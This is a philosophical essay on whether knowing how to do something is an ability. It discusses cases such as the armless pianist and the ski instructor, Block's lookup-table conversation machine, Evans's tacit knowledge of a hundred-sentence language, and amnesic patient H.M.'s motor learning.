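| | Armless pianist | Ski instructor who can't do the stunt | Susie, who annoys Joe by accident | Fit swimmer who has forgotten how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual verdict | Yes | Yes, but disputed | No | No |
| Bare ability | No | No | Yes | Depends on what "able" means |
| Success if one tried | Yes, if *C* includes having arms | Depends on what stops him | Yes, unless we add a further condition | No |
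| Guidance by intention | Yes, if the disposition is to play *with arms* | No | No | No |
| Ability with understanding | Yes, if the ability is to play *with arms* | No | No | No |
| Answering on the fly | Yes, if she lacks only the means to act | No | No | No |

### Ability without knowledge

In Hawley's example, Susie likes to annoy Joe and believes that she does it by smoking. In fact, her tapping on her cigarette box annoys him, and she does that whenever she smokes. Susie can annoy Joe whenever she wants to, but she doesn't seem to know how. The case is therefore a counterexample to the bare ability analysis, and it also shows why Hawley's condition is not sufficient.

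Williams has another counterexample to the bare ability analysis. Stan makes triangles with three equal sides by gluing together equal lengths of wood. Such triangles always have three equal angles, so Stan can make equiangular triangles. But he has no idea what an angle is, so he doesn't know how to make them. Unlike his ability, Stan's knowledge of how to do something depends partly on how he thinks of the task.

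Setiya's analysis gives the right verdict on Susie if she doesn't annoy Joe *intentionally*. Cath thinks she doesn't, because Susie is mistaken about how she annoys him. But if a false belief stops Susie from annoying Joe intentionally, an account of acting intentionally presumably has to mention beliefs. Cath reports Pavese's 2018 argument that doing something intentionally requires a true belief about how to do it. If that is right, Setiya's analysis handles Susie only by relying on the sort of cognitive state it was supposed to do without. Löwenstein and Habgood-Coote avoid this difficulty because they include such a state from the start. Susie misunderstands what it takes to annoy Joe, and if she had to work out how to do it, she would come up with the wrong answer.

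Williams deals with Susie by completing Hawley's account. On his version, someone who knows how to do something would usually succeed if she tried, *because* she has a reliable method that she is entitled to believe will usually work. Suppose a woman would survive an avalanche by making swimming motions, but believes in this method only because she has misread a book of bad advice about floods. She isn't entitled to that belief, so on Williams's account she doesn't know how to survive an avalanche.

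It is harder to say whether Susie has a reliable method. Smoking while tapping a cigarette box reliably annoys Joe, but smoking without tapping doesn't. Williams suggests describing her method as she would, which makes it unreliable. He admits that someone might say she knows how to annoy Joe but doesn't know how she does it, like people who can tell the sex of a day-old chick but can't say what they are looking for. This doesn't seem quite right, since the chick-sexer has no view about how he does it and Susie has a false one, but the case is less clear-cut than it first looks.

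The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the forgetful swimmer against intellectualists, but she is also a problem for some ability theorists. If being able to swim just means having the right limbs, muscles and lungs, then she is able to swim but doesn't know how. If it means that she would stay afloat if she tried, then she isn't able to swim, and even the bare ability analysis correctly implies that she doesn't know how. The other four analyses imply this too, because her attempt would fail, her intention to swim would not produce a stroke, and she no longer understands, and couldn't work out, what to do in the water.

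### The instructor

*Knowing How and Being Able* (Barker 2024) reports a study in which John Bengson, Marc Moffett and Jennifer Wright gave 190 people a story about Pat, a ski instructor who has taught complicated stunts for twenty years but has never been able to do them himself. Pat is a good skier and the most sought-after instructor in the business, and some of his students have competed in the Olympics. Of the 190 people, 81% judged that Pat knows how to do the stunts but can't do them.

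An ability theorist can reply that these people meant something else by "knows how". Barker thinks Pat knows how *one* does the stunts, in the sense in which she herself knows how one makes an espresso on a café's machine, although she can't be relied on to make one. Stanley similarly said in 2011 that Pat knows how one *ought* to do the stunts, not how he himself could do them. Even an intellectualist can therefore accept that knowing how, in the sense that matters here, requires ability.

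Bengson and Moffett anticipate this reply. They compare Pat with Albert, an unathletic scientist who knows which muscles a skier has to contract and when. Albert knows how one does the stunts, but they think only Pat knows how *to* do them. They explain the difference by saying that knowing how to do something is a state that could guide someone in doing it successfully and on purpose, even if it can't guide the person who is in it. Barker answers that Albert's knowledge could guide someone too, so on this account he knows how to do the stunts if Pat does.

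Requiring instructions that the person can carry out, as Pavese does for practical ways of thinking, would exclude both Albert and Pat. Albert couldn't contract the right muscles on cue in mid-air, and Pat can't carry out all his instructions either, or he would be able to do the stunts. It's hard to find a test that Pat passes and Albert fails, other than being a good teacher or being closer to succeeding. Knowing how to teach a stunt isn't knowing how to do it, as Ryle pointed out about giving good advice. And if being closer to succeeding is what counts, then ability matters to knowing how.

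The survey is good evidence that people say Pat knows how, but not that they mean the kind of knowing how that a skier shows when skiing. Boylan (2024), in *Knowing How is Knowing How You Are (or Could Have Been) Able*, argues that sentences about knowing how have two readings, only one of which entails ability. If that is right, ability theorists can defend their verdict on Pat.

### The argument from persistence

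The pianist is harder to explain away, because she once knew how to play in every sense. Williams says of a similar case, a champion cyclist who has just lost a leg, that he has forgotten nothing about riding a bicycle and could still teach others to ride. It would be odd to say that the accident had taken away his knowledge as well as his leg. An argument for an inner state can start from here:

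1. The pianist knows how to play, although she can't play now.
2. So her knowing how to play isn't her being able to play now.
3. Another woman, who lost her arms before she ever touched a piano, can't play either, and she doesn't know how.
4. So the pianist differs from the other woman in some way other than what the two of them can now do at a keyboard.
5. So something in the pianist survived the accident, and her knowing how to play depends on it.

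A second example from Williams shows that a history of practice isn't what matters. This answers a possible objection to the move from step 4 to step 5, that the difference between the women could be in their pasts, since one practised for years and the other didn't. Suppose that the cyclist's co-ordination deteriorates badly during six months of convalescence. His past still contains years of cycling, yet we might well say that he no longer knows how to ride. Bengson and Moffett make the same point by imagining an exact physical and mental duplicate of a swimmer that comes into existence this minute. They think it would know how to swim, although it had never been in the water. People may disagree about the duplicate, but the cyclist example is enough without it.

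A follower of Ryle might answer that the two women differ in many things they can do now, since the pianist still uses her skill when she corrects a pupil's playing. This is true, but a music critic who has never played might do some of these things just as well, and Pat does the equivalent for ski stunts. The difference between the pianist and the critic must have something to do with playing. A natural suggestion is that the pianist would be able to play if she had arms.

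The argument doesn't favour intellectualists, even if step 5 is correct. On Stanley and Williamson's analysis, the pianist knows of some way of playing that it is a way for her to play. Williams objects that his cyclist no longer has any way of riding a bicycle, and normally knows this. It is also hard to say that what survives is a familiarity with how playing feels. Shieber, in *What our Rylean Ancestors Knew*, points out that a paralysed pianist may have lost the feeling of playing along with the use of his limbs. He would recognise the right way of playing by its feel if he could move them, but then he would also be able to play.

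### General and specific ability

An ability theorist can therefore accept that the pianist still knows how to play, and reply that in one sense she is still able to. Barker borrows the philosopher Alfred Mele's distinction between *specific* ability, which requires an opportunity, and *general* ability, which we credit people with even when we know they have no opportunity to use it. A pastry chef who has run out of butter this morning lacks the specific ability to make puff pastry but keeps the general ability. Cath cites an example of Paul Snowdon's in which an explosion destroys all the sugar in the world and people still know how to make Christmas pudding.

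On Barker's view, the pianist still has the general ability to play the piano with her hands. The accident took away only the specific ability, which she would recover if she miraculously got her hands back. Habgood-Coote's analysis allows a similar answer, since he says that being able to work out how to do something entails being able to do it only when the "enabling conditions" are in place. Having arms could be one of them. Step 2 of the argument from persistence then remains true, but it shows only that knowing how isn't a specific ability.

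This is reasonable for the chef, who hasn't changed and only lacks butter. The pianist's arms, however, were part of her. If we can count them among her circumstances, we need to know what else we can count. The forgetful swimmer would swim if her memory were restored. By Barker's reasoning about the pianist, the swimmer has kept the general ability to swim and lacks only the specific one. But she doesn't know how to swim, so either knowing how isn't the general ability, or we may imagine arms restored, but not memories, when we ask whether someone would succeed.

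Barker considers a related worry about an 88-year-old who is too frail to swim. She grants that it may sound odd to count someone's general physical condition among the circumstances, but replies that a runner with a sprained ankle isn't in normal circumstances for running. That seems fair, but memory loss can be just as temporary, and it is no more normal.

Hawley's account faces the same difficulty. Ludușan quotes her description of a woman who knows how to make delicious bread when she has the ingredients and the normal use of her body, is concentrating, and has an oven that doesn't break down halfway through. If we extend this list of conditions until it excludes every possible failure, we are saying only that she succeeds in the circumstances in which she succeeds. Hawley thought this circularity was harmless, partly because we often explain competence by describing what competent people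 do. She also suggested requiring only that the baker would *usually* succeed, which is the option Ludușan prefers. This shortens the list but leaves open whether a working memory belongs on it.

I know of no rule about what we can restore that puts arms and strong fingers on one side and memory on the other without relying on some idea of what knowing how is. The rule that we can restore anything that isn't part of the person's knowing how gives the right verdicts, but we have to understand knowing how already to apply it. The rule that we can restore whatever a person has without training wouldn't let us restore the finger strength a pianist gained through training, yet if illness weakens her fingers, she hasn't forgotten how to play. Ryle would not have minded this if he wasn't trying to define knowing how in more basic terms, but it is a serious problem for anyone who is.

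### Why the pianist would play

When we ask whether the pianist would play if she had arms, we imagine giving her back her arms and leaving the rest of her unchanged. Williams does the same with the cyclist whose co-ordination has deteriorated. We judge that he no longer knows how to ride because, *given the co-ordination he has now*, he would fall off even if he had both legs. The woman who never learned to play would also fail if she had arms. So the pianist has the general ability because of some condition that she is in now and the other woman isn't.

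The same pattern appears in a case where the person could not succeed in any normal circumstances. Bengson and Moffett describe Louis, a mathematician who knows a method for finding any digit in the decimal expansion of π. He knows how to find the 10⁴⁶th digit, but no human being could live long enough or remember enough to do it. Barker replies that Louis can at least start the calculation, and so can exercise his ability without finishing. Ludușan replies that the relevant ability is to find digits within human reach. He adds that if Louis's memory and computing power miraculously grew, Louis would need nothing else to find the digit. When we imagine him succeeding, we keep fixed the grasp of the method that he already has.

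On Lewis's analysis of dispositions, whether the pianist still has the disposition to play depends on how we treat her arms. If they are part of the disposition's basis, she has lost the disposition, because only some of that basis remains. If having arms is instead part of the condition in which she would play, she still has the disposition, and its basis is whatever else in her would help to cause the playing. Her case differs from that of a masked disposition, such as that of a poison taken with its antidote, because the accident destroyed part of what enabled her to play.

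The pianist still knows how to play after losing her arms, whereas the swimmer has forgotten how to swim even though her limbs are intact. We can reasonably expect this difference in knowledge to come from the nervous system, since forgetting how to swim presumably changes something there even if the muscles stay the same.

A dispositionalist can accept all of this. Asked what makes it true that the pianist would play, they could cite another disposition, such as the readiness of certain nerve cells to send signals in the right order when she means to play a scale. That readiness is internal, could have survived the accident, and would help to explain her playing if she had arms again. Anyone who claims that it must have a categorical basis needs a further argument, because the pianist's case shows only that something lasted. Only a dispositionalist who held that nothing in the pianist's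 present condition accounts for her general ability would be unable to answer the question, and none of the five analyses implies this. Williams's analysis even requires having a reliable method, though he leaves aside how, or whether, the method causes success.

It also doesn't follow that the pianist's knowing how to play is identical to whatever survived in her. Bengson and Moffett, in *Non-propositional Intellectualism*, hold that a person's knowing how is grounded in attitudes to propositions but doesn't consist in them. A dispositionalist can similarly say that the pianist's knowing how to play is a general ability, which she has because of what her nervous system has kept.

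## Could two agents behave alike while only one of them knows how?

Suppose again that Vera wins the rook ending by working out her moves from a few principles, and Tomas wins it by using stored replies. If only Vera knows how to win it, then no amount of success, actual or possible, is enough for knowing how.

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes an extreme case of this idea, a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply.

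### Aunt Bertha's replies

In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Block first turns the test into the best definition he can find, on which intelligence in conversation is the *capacity* to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He chooses "capacity" over "disposition" so that the definition covers people who are paralysed or pretending to be stupid. "Intelligence" here means being able to think at all, not being cleverer than other people.

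He then describes a machine that meets the definition. Its programmers list every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour, perhaps by imagining what one programmer's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge answers, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and types the fourth. It always has a sensible reply, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of it.

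The machine in this example can hold a conversation in English. If it nevertheless doesn't know how to hold one, then the bare ability analysis is false, and so is any other account that requires only that someone would succeed. On Löwenstein's account, the machine wouldn't count as knowing how, because knowing how requires understanding.

Block calls his own view *psychologism*, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. He reads *The Concept of Mind* as a direct attack on it. Psychologism rules out at least one kind of processing, but it doesn't require every intelligent being to think as humans do. Block imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose minds turn out to work quite differently from ours. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that they aren't intelligent.

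Block's reason for excluding the machine's kind of processing is clearest in a story about chess. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, white against one and black against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other. His moves are brilliant, but he doesn't know how to play brilliant chess. Block adds in a note that borrowing is only part of the problem. If the machine's table had come into existence by a cosmic accident, the machine would be no more intelligent, because its processing would be just as simple. His case therefore depends on the claim that intelligence needs a certain "richness" of processing, and he admits that he can't say much about what this richness is.

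### How fast the table grows

Suppose the judge has ten possible remarks at each turn and the programmers store one reply to each. They need 10 replies for the first turn, 100 for the second and 1,000 for the third, because the right reply depends on the whole conversation so far. With *b* possible remarks and *n* turns, the total is *b* + *b*² + … + *bⁿ*, and nearly all of it comes from the last turn.

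| Possible remarks at each turn | Turns | Replies to store |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 1,110 |
| 10 | 50 | about 10⁵⁰ |
| 10¹⁵ | 50 | about 10⁷⁵⁰ |
| 10³⁶⁷ | 50 | about 10¹⁸³⁵⁰ |

The figure of 10¹⁵ is Block's admittedly arbitrary guess at the number of meaningful twenty-word sentences. His own total is 10¹⁵⁰⁰, because he counts all hundred sentences of an hour's conversation and not just the judge's fifty. The figure of 10³⁶⁷ comes from *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott 2013), which allows remarks of up to 500 characters, built mostly from the 10,000 most common words. Its total is about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, slightly lower than the table's. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

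Tomas's list would be far smaller, because the right move in an ending depends on the position and hardly at all on how the players reached it. Two kings, two rooks and a pawn can stand on 64 squares in at most 64⁵ ways, which is about a billion, or two billion if we count whose turn it is. Chess programs use tables like this, so we can ask whether stored replies amount to knowing how by considering something that can be built.

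### Three replies to Block

Block argues that even a machine that couldn't physically exist can refute the definition. The definition says what intelligence *is*, so a logically possible exception is enough. Similarly, we could reject a definition of life that implied that paper clips were alive, even if we had no better one. Block also suggests that the machine might be physically possible, if matter somewhere is infinitely divisible and a tape of any length could fit inside a head.

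The computer scientist Stuart Shieber, in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), replies that physics limits how much information a region can hold, however finely its matter divides. He assumes a generous capacity of 10²⁰⁰ bits for the whole universe. A table with a separate entry for every possible text of *n* bits needs at least 2ⁿ entries, so a memory of that size can cover texts of only about 670 bits. English carries about one bit per character, and 670 characters take less than a minute to say. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber lowers the limit to about 27 seconds, because signals need time to cross a large memory. With a more realistic storage density and a memory a mile in radius, the limit falls to under six seconds.

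This is excellent evidence that nobody who chats for ten minutes on any subject the judge chooses is using a table. But Shieber accepts that Block's machine is conceivable, and repairs the definition by requiring that the speaker's storage not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. This adds the kind of condition Block wanted, one on what is inside the speaker.

A better answer for Ryle is that he was offering signs that usually settle whether someone has a skill, not a definition. The calculation supports him. On this answer, the conceivable machine refutes only people who say that intelligence consists in giving sensible replies. Our ordinary words may also have no settled use for something with 10⁷⁵⁰ stored replies. Block himself isn't sure what he would say if human beings turned out to work like his machine, and he allows that he might then have to call the machine intelligent.

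Another reply is that any table eventually runs out, whereas a speaker of English seems able to go on indefinitely. Block points out that people run out too, since nobody could pass a test that lasted five hundred years. His opponent can say that a person *would* go on, given unlimited memory and freedom from boredom and death. Block agrees, but says that describing this case requires separating a person's mechanisms for language from her memory and motives, which a behaviourist isn't entitled to do.

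That is a fair objection to behaviourism, but someone who takes knowing how to be a disposition can reply that the person and the machine would act differently if given more resources. According to Ludușan, the mathematician Louis needed only more memory and computing power to find his distant digit of π. Block's machine, even with more blank tape, would still have nothing to type when its stored conversations ended. However, we can't describe this test without saying what stays the same inside the person and the machine.

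The machine can also behave, within the hour, as if it had learned something. Suppose the judge says that his name is Pradeep and asks for it half an hour later. As McDermott explains, the table contains a branch on which the judge said "Pradeep" and others on which he said "Fred" or "Michio", so the machine gives the right name. It could respond just as well to lessons in a new card game. It still lacks a single place to store the name, on which all its later uses of the name would depend. McDermott points out that adding such a place would let the programmers merge a huge number of branches into one, but the result would no longer be a pure table.

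McDermott also has a more radical defence of the machine. Suppose psychologists write a program that models a human mind so well that we are willing to call the program intelligent. Programmers often speed up a program by working out its results in advance and storing them in a table. An automatic procedure could in principle do this to the whole program, leaving only the table. McDermott concludes that we should credit the table with whatever mental states we credited the program with.

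McDermott is right that calling the machine trivial because its search procedure is simple is misleading, since nearly everything that matters is in the table. But each step in replacing computation with stored results guarantees only that the answers stay the same. Ryle's two boys also give the same answers, though one of them multiplies by rote. McDermott's argument therefore also depends on the premise that storing results in advance never takes away intelligence, which Block denies.

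### A hundred sentences

In "Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge" (1981), Gareth Evans describes a language with ten names (*a*, *b*, *c* and so on) and ten predicates (*F*, *G*, *H* and so on). Every sentence consists of one name and one predicate, so there are a hundred sentences. For example, *a* stands for John and *F* means "is bald", so *Fa* means that John is bald. Wright (1986) describes Evans's language in detail in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*.

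Two different theories can give the same meaning for each of the sentences. One has a hundred axioms, each giving the meaning of a whole sentence. The other has twenty-one. Ten give the person each name stands for, ten give what each predicate applies to, and the last gives the rule that a sentence is true if and only if its predicate applies to whoever its name stands for.

Suppose Ida has learned the hundred sentences one by one from a phrasebook and treats each as a single unit, while Omar has learned the twenty words. If we test them on the hundred sentences, they give the same answers. Evans nevertheless thinks evidence could favour the shorter theory as an account of a speaker like Omar. While Omar is still learning, he can understand a sentence he has never heard if he has met its two words elsewhere. And if he loses one sentence through injury or forgetting, he tends to lose all the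 others that share a word with it. If he forgets the name *a*, he loses ten sentences, and if he also forgets *F*, he loses nineteen in all. Ida, by contrast, could forget *Fa* and keep the other ninety-nine.

Evans says that Omar *tacitly knows* the axioms about the words. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* explains that philosophers introduced this term because speakers can rarely state the rules of their language and have little or no conscious access to them. Evans defines his version by a disposition. In slightly simplified form:

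*U* tacitly knows that *a* stands for John ⟺ *U* has a disposition such that, for any predicate Φ, if *U* tacitly knows that Φ applies to just the things that are ψ, and hears Φ*a*, then *U* will judge that what was said is true if and only if John is ψ

He gives a matching definition for predicates but no separate one for the axiom about combining words, because these dispositions already cover how a name and a predicate combine.

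Wright points out that these are dispositions to make judgements about whole sentences. Ida makes the same judgements, so the dispositions don't yet seem to give us a reason to describe Omar differently. Evans answers that he means "disposition" in a *full-blooded* sense, in which to ascribe a disposition is to ascribe an underlying state that causes the behaviour. For Omar, Evans requires that "there should be 20 such states", one for each word. Two of them help to cause his response to any given sentence, and each helps to cause his responses to ten sentences. Ida has a hundred states, each of which causes her response to one sentence.

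For Evans, having a disposition is being in a particular state, which Ryle denied. But Evans reached this position by choosing a meaning for "disposition", so he hasn't shown that dispositions must have causal bases. He also identifies the states by what they cause, which leaves open whether they are categorical. He expected a complete account of a speaker's nervous system to settle how many such states there are.

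Evans doesn't think that Omar *believes* the axioms. He gives the example of a rat that avoids a food that once made it sick. We might say that the rat believes the food is poisonous, but this "belief" only leads it to avoid the food. A man who believes that a food is poisonous might avoid it, give it to an enemy, or take small daily doses to build up resistance, depending on what else he believes and wants. Omar's tacit knowledge that *a* stands for John is like the rat's state because it only produces judgements about what sentences mean. Tacit knowledge of this kind therefore gives little support to intellectualists, who need ordinary knowledge.

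Wright doubts that Evans needs the axioms. We could keep the list of a hundred meanings and add that a single state of Omar's nervous system helps to cause his understanding of every sentence containing *a*. This fits the evidence about learning and loss equally well, without linking the state to John. The objection seems right insofar as the evidence shows only that Omar's responses have shared causes, and describing those causes as knowledge of what *a* stands for is a further step.

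### When is a rule tacitly known?

Martin Davies developed Evans's idea into a general account of tacit knowledge, which Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, places between two more familiar ways of having a rule. A system has a rule *explicitly* if it stores the rule and consults it, as an expert system consults its database. A system merely *conforms* to a rule if its behaviour fits the rule, whatever happens inside. Conformity is easy to achieve, since a program that sorts pictures of cats and dogs may conform equally well to a rule about ears and a rule about pupils. A system tacitly knows a rule if the rule describes a structure that causes the system's behaviour, without being stored as a sentence.

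Davies sets three conditions, which we can apply to the language of a hundred sentences:

- **Semantic description.** We must be able to describe what goes into the system and what comes out by what they mean. Omar hears a sentence about John and makes a judgement about John.
- **Syntactic structure.** Inputs that are alike in meaning must share a feature that can make a causal difference inside the system. All the sentences about John contain the sound or mark *a*, and Omar's brain can respond to it.
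- **Causal systematicity.** A single mechanism must account for all the responses that fit the rule. In Omar, the same state is at work whenever he hears a sentence with *a* in it.

Ida fails the last condition because her ten judgements about John, though they fit the rule that *a* stands for John, have ten separate causes. Block's machine also fails it, with vastly more separate causes. Its branch for "Pradeep" shares nothing with its branch for "Michio" that could cause both replies. Davies thought that artificial neural networks fail the condition too, but Budding argues that some language models meet it.

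Jerry Fodor defended tacit knowledge against Ryle in "The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation" (1968). People know how to do many things they can't explain, such as tying their shoes. Fodor considers a machine that runs through a series of operations to give the best possible simulation of what such a person does. If a description of those operations would answer the question "How does one tie one's shoes?", he concludes that the person tacitly knows that answer. He defends this inference with the principle that like effects have like causes.

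Block's machine gives us reason to be cautious about that principle, because it produces replies like Aunt Bertha's in a different way. Fodor could say that a table isn't the *best* simulation, and for real people that is surely true. But a simulation can match all of Omar's answers and still work like Ida. To choose between simulations, we need to know how the person learns, makes mistakes and forgets, which is the kind of evidence that Evans added. Even then, we have only found the structure that produces the person's behaviour, and we need another argument to show that it counts as knowledge.

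### Do Ida and Omar behave alike?

Ryle can reply that Ida and Omar don't behave alike. They agree on a hundred sentences, but Ryle's tests for knowing how also cover learning and correction, and the two speakers would respond very differently to some ordinary events.

| What happens | Ida | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Someone uses an eleventh name in one sentence and explains the sentence | She understands that sentence | He understands ten sentences |
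| A teacher shows from one sentence that *a* stands for Harry, not John | She corrects one judgement | He corrects ten |
| An illness takes away the name *a* or, in Ida's case, the sentence *Fa* | She loses one sentence | He loses ten |

Each row describes a difference in what the two speakers would do, so on this view we can tell them apart without mentioning a state inside either one. We can also say that Ida knows what all hundred sentences mean, but only Omar knows how to use the words. Evans's own evidence also consists of differences in what speakers would do. Wright thinks Evans was wrong to leave the final decision to neurophysiology, because facts about learning and loss would determine which neurophysiological theory we accepted.

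This is a strong answer for two ordinary speakers. A defender of Block could try to weaken it by giving Ida a larger phrasebook that lists what to say after every possible series of lessons and corrections, just as Block's table lists what to say after every possible conversation. Until the lists ran out, this new Ida would learn a name from one sentence and correct ten judgements at once. She would match Omar on the first two rows of the table, but no single state would underlie her judgements about John.

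The third row is harder to match because the phrasebook lists only remarks, and an injury isn't a remark. If we erase one entry, Ida loses one reply at one point in one possible series of lessons. If we damage Omar's state for *a*, he loses ten sentences whatever lessons he has had. To match him under every possible injury, Ida would need Omar's structure instead of a phrasebook, with one part whose loss affected just those ten sentences, another for the ten that contain *b*, and so on.

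Whether Omar and someone with the enormous phrasebook could have exactly the same dispositions, but different kinds of basis for them, depends on which conditions we count. If we count only what people can say and do to each other, they could, at least in principle. If we also count injuries to particular parts of the brain, it is very hard to see how they could. Ryle never says which conditions he would count. We normally say that someone knows French without asking what a brain injury would do to him, which suggests leaving injuries out. But then Ryle has no way to distinguish Omar from the person with the phrasebook.

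### Following a rule wrongly

In a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Ryle, Julia Tanney says that following a rule is itself an achievement. People do it well or badly, learn it by practice and often need correction. Explaining someone's intelligent performance by a rule that she follows therefore restarts Ryle's regress. This objection to tacit rules doesn't depend on how alike two speakers are.

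Tanney doesn't object to tacit rules if "tacit" means only that a person once learned some lessons, no longer needs to rehearse them, and can still use them to correct herself and others. She objects to a hidden mechanism that is supposed to apply the rules for the person. If the mechanism can apply a rule wrongly, its success needs explaining as much as the person's did. If it can't, because it merely does whatever it does, she thinks we should wonder whether we are still talking about thinking.

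Suppose Omar usually takes sentences with *a* to be about John, but takes them to be about Harry when he is tired. We want to call the judgements he makes when tired mistakes about *a*. But the same state in his brain may have produced both sets of judgements, and we can't tell from a description of its causes which ones were mistakes. We could equally describe the state as conforming to the rule that *a* stands for John when Omar is rested and for Harry when he is tired.

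The objection is powerful against anyone who takes Fodor's little man in the head literally. It is much weaker against Evans, who doesn't claim that Omar follows the axioms. He even says it makes no sense to suppose that a speaker still has a piece of tacit knowledge but went wrong because he wasn't thinking of the rule. For Evans, the axiom describes a cause of Omar's judgements. Something else has to make some of them mistakes, perhaps how other speakers use *a*, or Omar's readiness to withdraw them once he has slept.

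Evans can accept this, but he then has only part of an account of knowing how. Twenty states can explain why Omar's judgements go together and why he loses them together, but not why it is right to judge that *Fa* is about John. Ryle can reply here, because he counts noticing and correcting one's own mistakes among the exercises of a skill. But he too describes only what Omar would do, and someone could "correct" a right judgement to a wrong one.

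Ryle and Evans still disagree about which facts explain which. Evans thinks Omar picks up new sentences quickly *because* a single state is at work whenever he hears *a*. A strict follower of Ryle will say that Omar's quickness is part of what we mean when we say he understands the word, and that its cause is a matter for neurologists. Both could be true, since Evans's claim is about Omar and the Rylean's is about the word "understands". The two views differ only over someone who matches Omar in everything speakers can test but has no such state, and nobody could be like that outside very small languages and chess endings.

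Tomas could exist, because a list of moves for the rook ending would fit in a computer. For that ending alone, a follower of Ryle has no reason to deny that Tomas knows how to win, while Block would say that the moves aren't the product of Tomas's intelligence. The dispute is easier to settle if we add a second pawn to the board. Vera can apply her principles to the new position and may find a way to win, but Tomas's list has no entry for it.

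## What has research on motor skill found behind knowing how?

We can stipulate what is inside Vera and Tomas because they are imaginary, but researchers have to find out what is inside real people. One way is to see which skills survive when someone loses part of the brain.

The most famous case is Henry Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. In 1953, when he was 27, the surgeon William Scoville tried to control his severe epilepsy by removing the inner part of the temporal lobe on both sides of his brain, including much of the hippocampus. H.M. had far fewer seizures afterwards, but he forgot new events as soon as his attention moved on. Milner, Corkin and Teuber (1968), in *Further analysis of the hippocampal amnesic syndrome*, report that in 1962 he had an IQ of 118 but a memory quotient of 64, on a scale where 100 is average.

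### Thirty trials at the mirror

The psychologist Brenda Milner took several tasks to Hartford, Connecticut, to find out whether H.M. could still learn anything. In *Brenda Milner on Early Clues to the Cerebral Organization of Memory* (2022), she describes the one he learned. H.M. had to draw a pencil line around a five-pointed star, between its two outlines, while seeing the star and his hand only in a mirror. Most people do badly at first, especially at the points, where the hand tends to move in the wrong direction.

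H.M. did 30 trials over three days. Milner counted an error each time his pencil strayed outside the outlines, and her graph, published in 1962, shows an ordinary learning curve, with H.M. improving with practice. Squire (2009), in *The Legacy of Patient H.M. for Neuroscience*, says H.M. acquired the skill within ten trials and retained it very well across the three days. Yet he never remembered having done the task before. After the last trial, he told Milner he would have expected it to be rather difficult, but that he seemed to have "done pretty well".

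Milner reported no figures for people with normal memories, but Gabrieli, Corkin and colleagues (1993) did, in *Intact acquisition and long-term retention of mirror-tracing skill in Alzheimer's disease*. They found that patients with amnesia or Alzheimer's disease learned mirror tracing as well as healthy people and kept the skill as well over 24 hours, although the patients remembered the sessions poorly. The patients also did as well as healthy people when they switched to a different pattern, so they had not just memorised one set of hand movements. H.M. took part too. A caption in a textbook, Macmillan's *Implicit memory without explicit memory*, gives his schedule as seven trials a session on three successive days, and again after a week, 15 days and nearly a year. He still had the skill at the end.

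In another task, H.M. used a stylus to trace a maze that he couldn't see. He never learned the route, since he kept making as many errors as before, but he got through the maze faster and faster.

### From two memory systems to two kinds of knowledge

In 1980, Neal Cohen and Larry Squire showed that amnesic patients could learn to read mirror-reversed print as well as anyone else. They distinguished *declarative* memory, the conscious memory of facts and events, from *procedural* memory, the memory for skills. In their paper's title, they called this a "dissociation of knowing how and knowing that". Milner, Squire and Kandel (1998), in *Cognitive Neuroscience and the Study of Memory*, also trace the distinction back to Ryle. They add that declarative memory is propositional, because what it stores can be true or false, whereas other kinds of memory are neither true nor false.

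If they are right, H.M. looks like a counterexample to intellectualism:

1. On the first day, H.M. did not know how to trace the star in the mirror. On the third day, he did.
2. The change depended on something that he kept from one day to the next.
3. He kept no new knowledge of facts from one day to the next.
4. So what H.M. gained in learning how to trace the star was not knowledge of facts.

Step 3 goes beyond the evidence. H.M. forgot the sessions, but people often know a fact without remembering how they learned it. Most people who know that Lincoln was President during the American Civil War can't say when they found out. H.M. also learned some facts after his operation. Milner and colleagues reported in 1968 that he could draw an accurate floor plan of the bungalow where he had lived for the previous eight years, and knew that President Kennedy had been assassinated.

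An intellectualist could therefore say that on the third day H.M. knew, of a certain way of moving his hand, that *this* was a way for him to trace the star. He would have expected the task to be difficult, which is slightly awkward for this view, but someone can know a fact about a movement while making it and have no opinion about it beforehand. If skill is a disposition to know, as Stanley and Williamson hold, H.M. only needed to keep overnight a readiness to acquire this knowledge when he sat down at the mirror.

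### Instructions and acuity

The best-known intellectualist reply rejects step 1 instead. Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, point out that H.M. received spoken instructions each time he did the task, which he used while drawing and forgot afterwards. In their view, someone who has a skill must know what to do to start exercising it, as an archer knows that she can start to shoot by fitting an arrow to her bow. H.M. didn't keep this knowledge, so they conclude that he couldn't acquire motor skills.

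Stanley and Krakauer support this with a 2010 study by Shumita Roy and Norman Park, who gave amnesic patients unfamiliar tools. Nobody could work out what the tools were for by looking at them or trying them out. The patients' movements improved from day to day, but only if someone explained each tool and its use to them again every day. Stanley and Krakauer add that a tennis player who needed constant reminders of what a racket is could not play a match well.

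Stanley and Krakauer argue that these patients improved in *motor acuity*. As acuity improves with practice, a person's movements become smoother and vary less from one attempt to the next. They compare this to sharper eyesight and deny that it is knowledge of any kind. A skill like tennis needs both acuity and knowledge of facts, and both grow with practice. For example, when Dick Fosbury began to go over the high-jump bar backwards, other jumpers could learn that this was possible and then refine the new movement. Toner (2014), in *Knowledge of facts mediate "continuous improvement" in elite sport*, finds their argument compelling and applies it to athletes already at the top of their sport.

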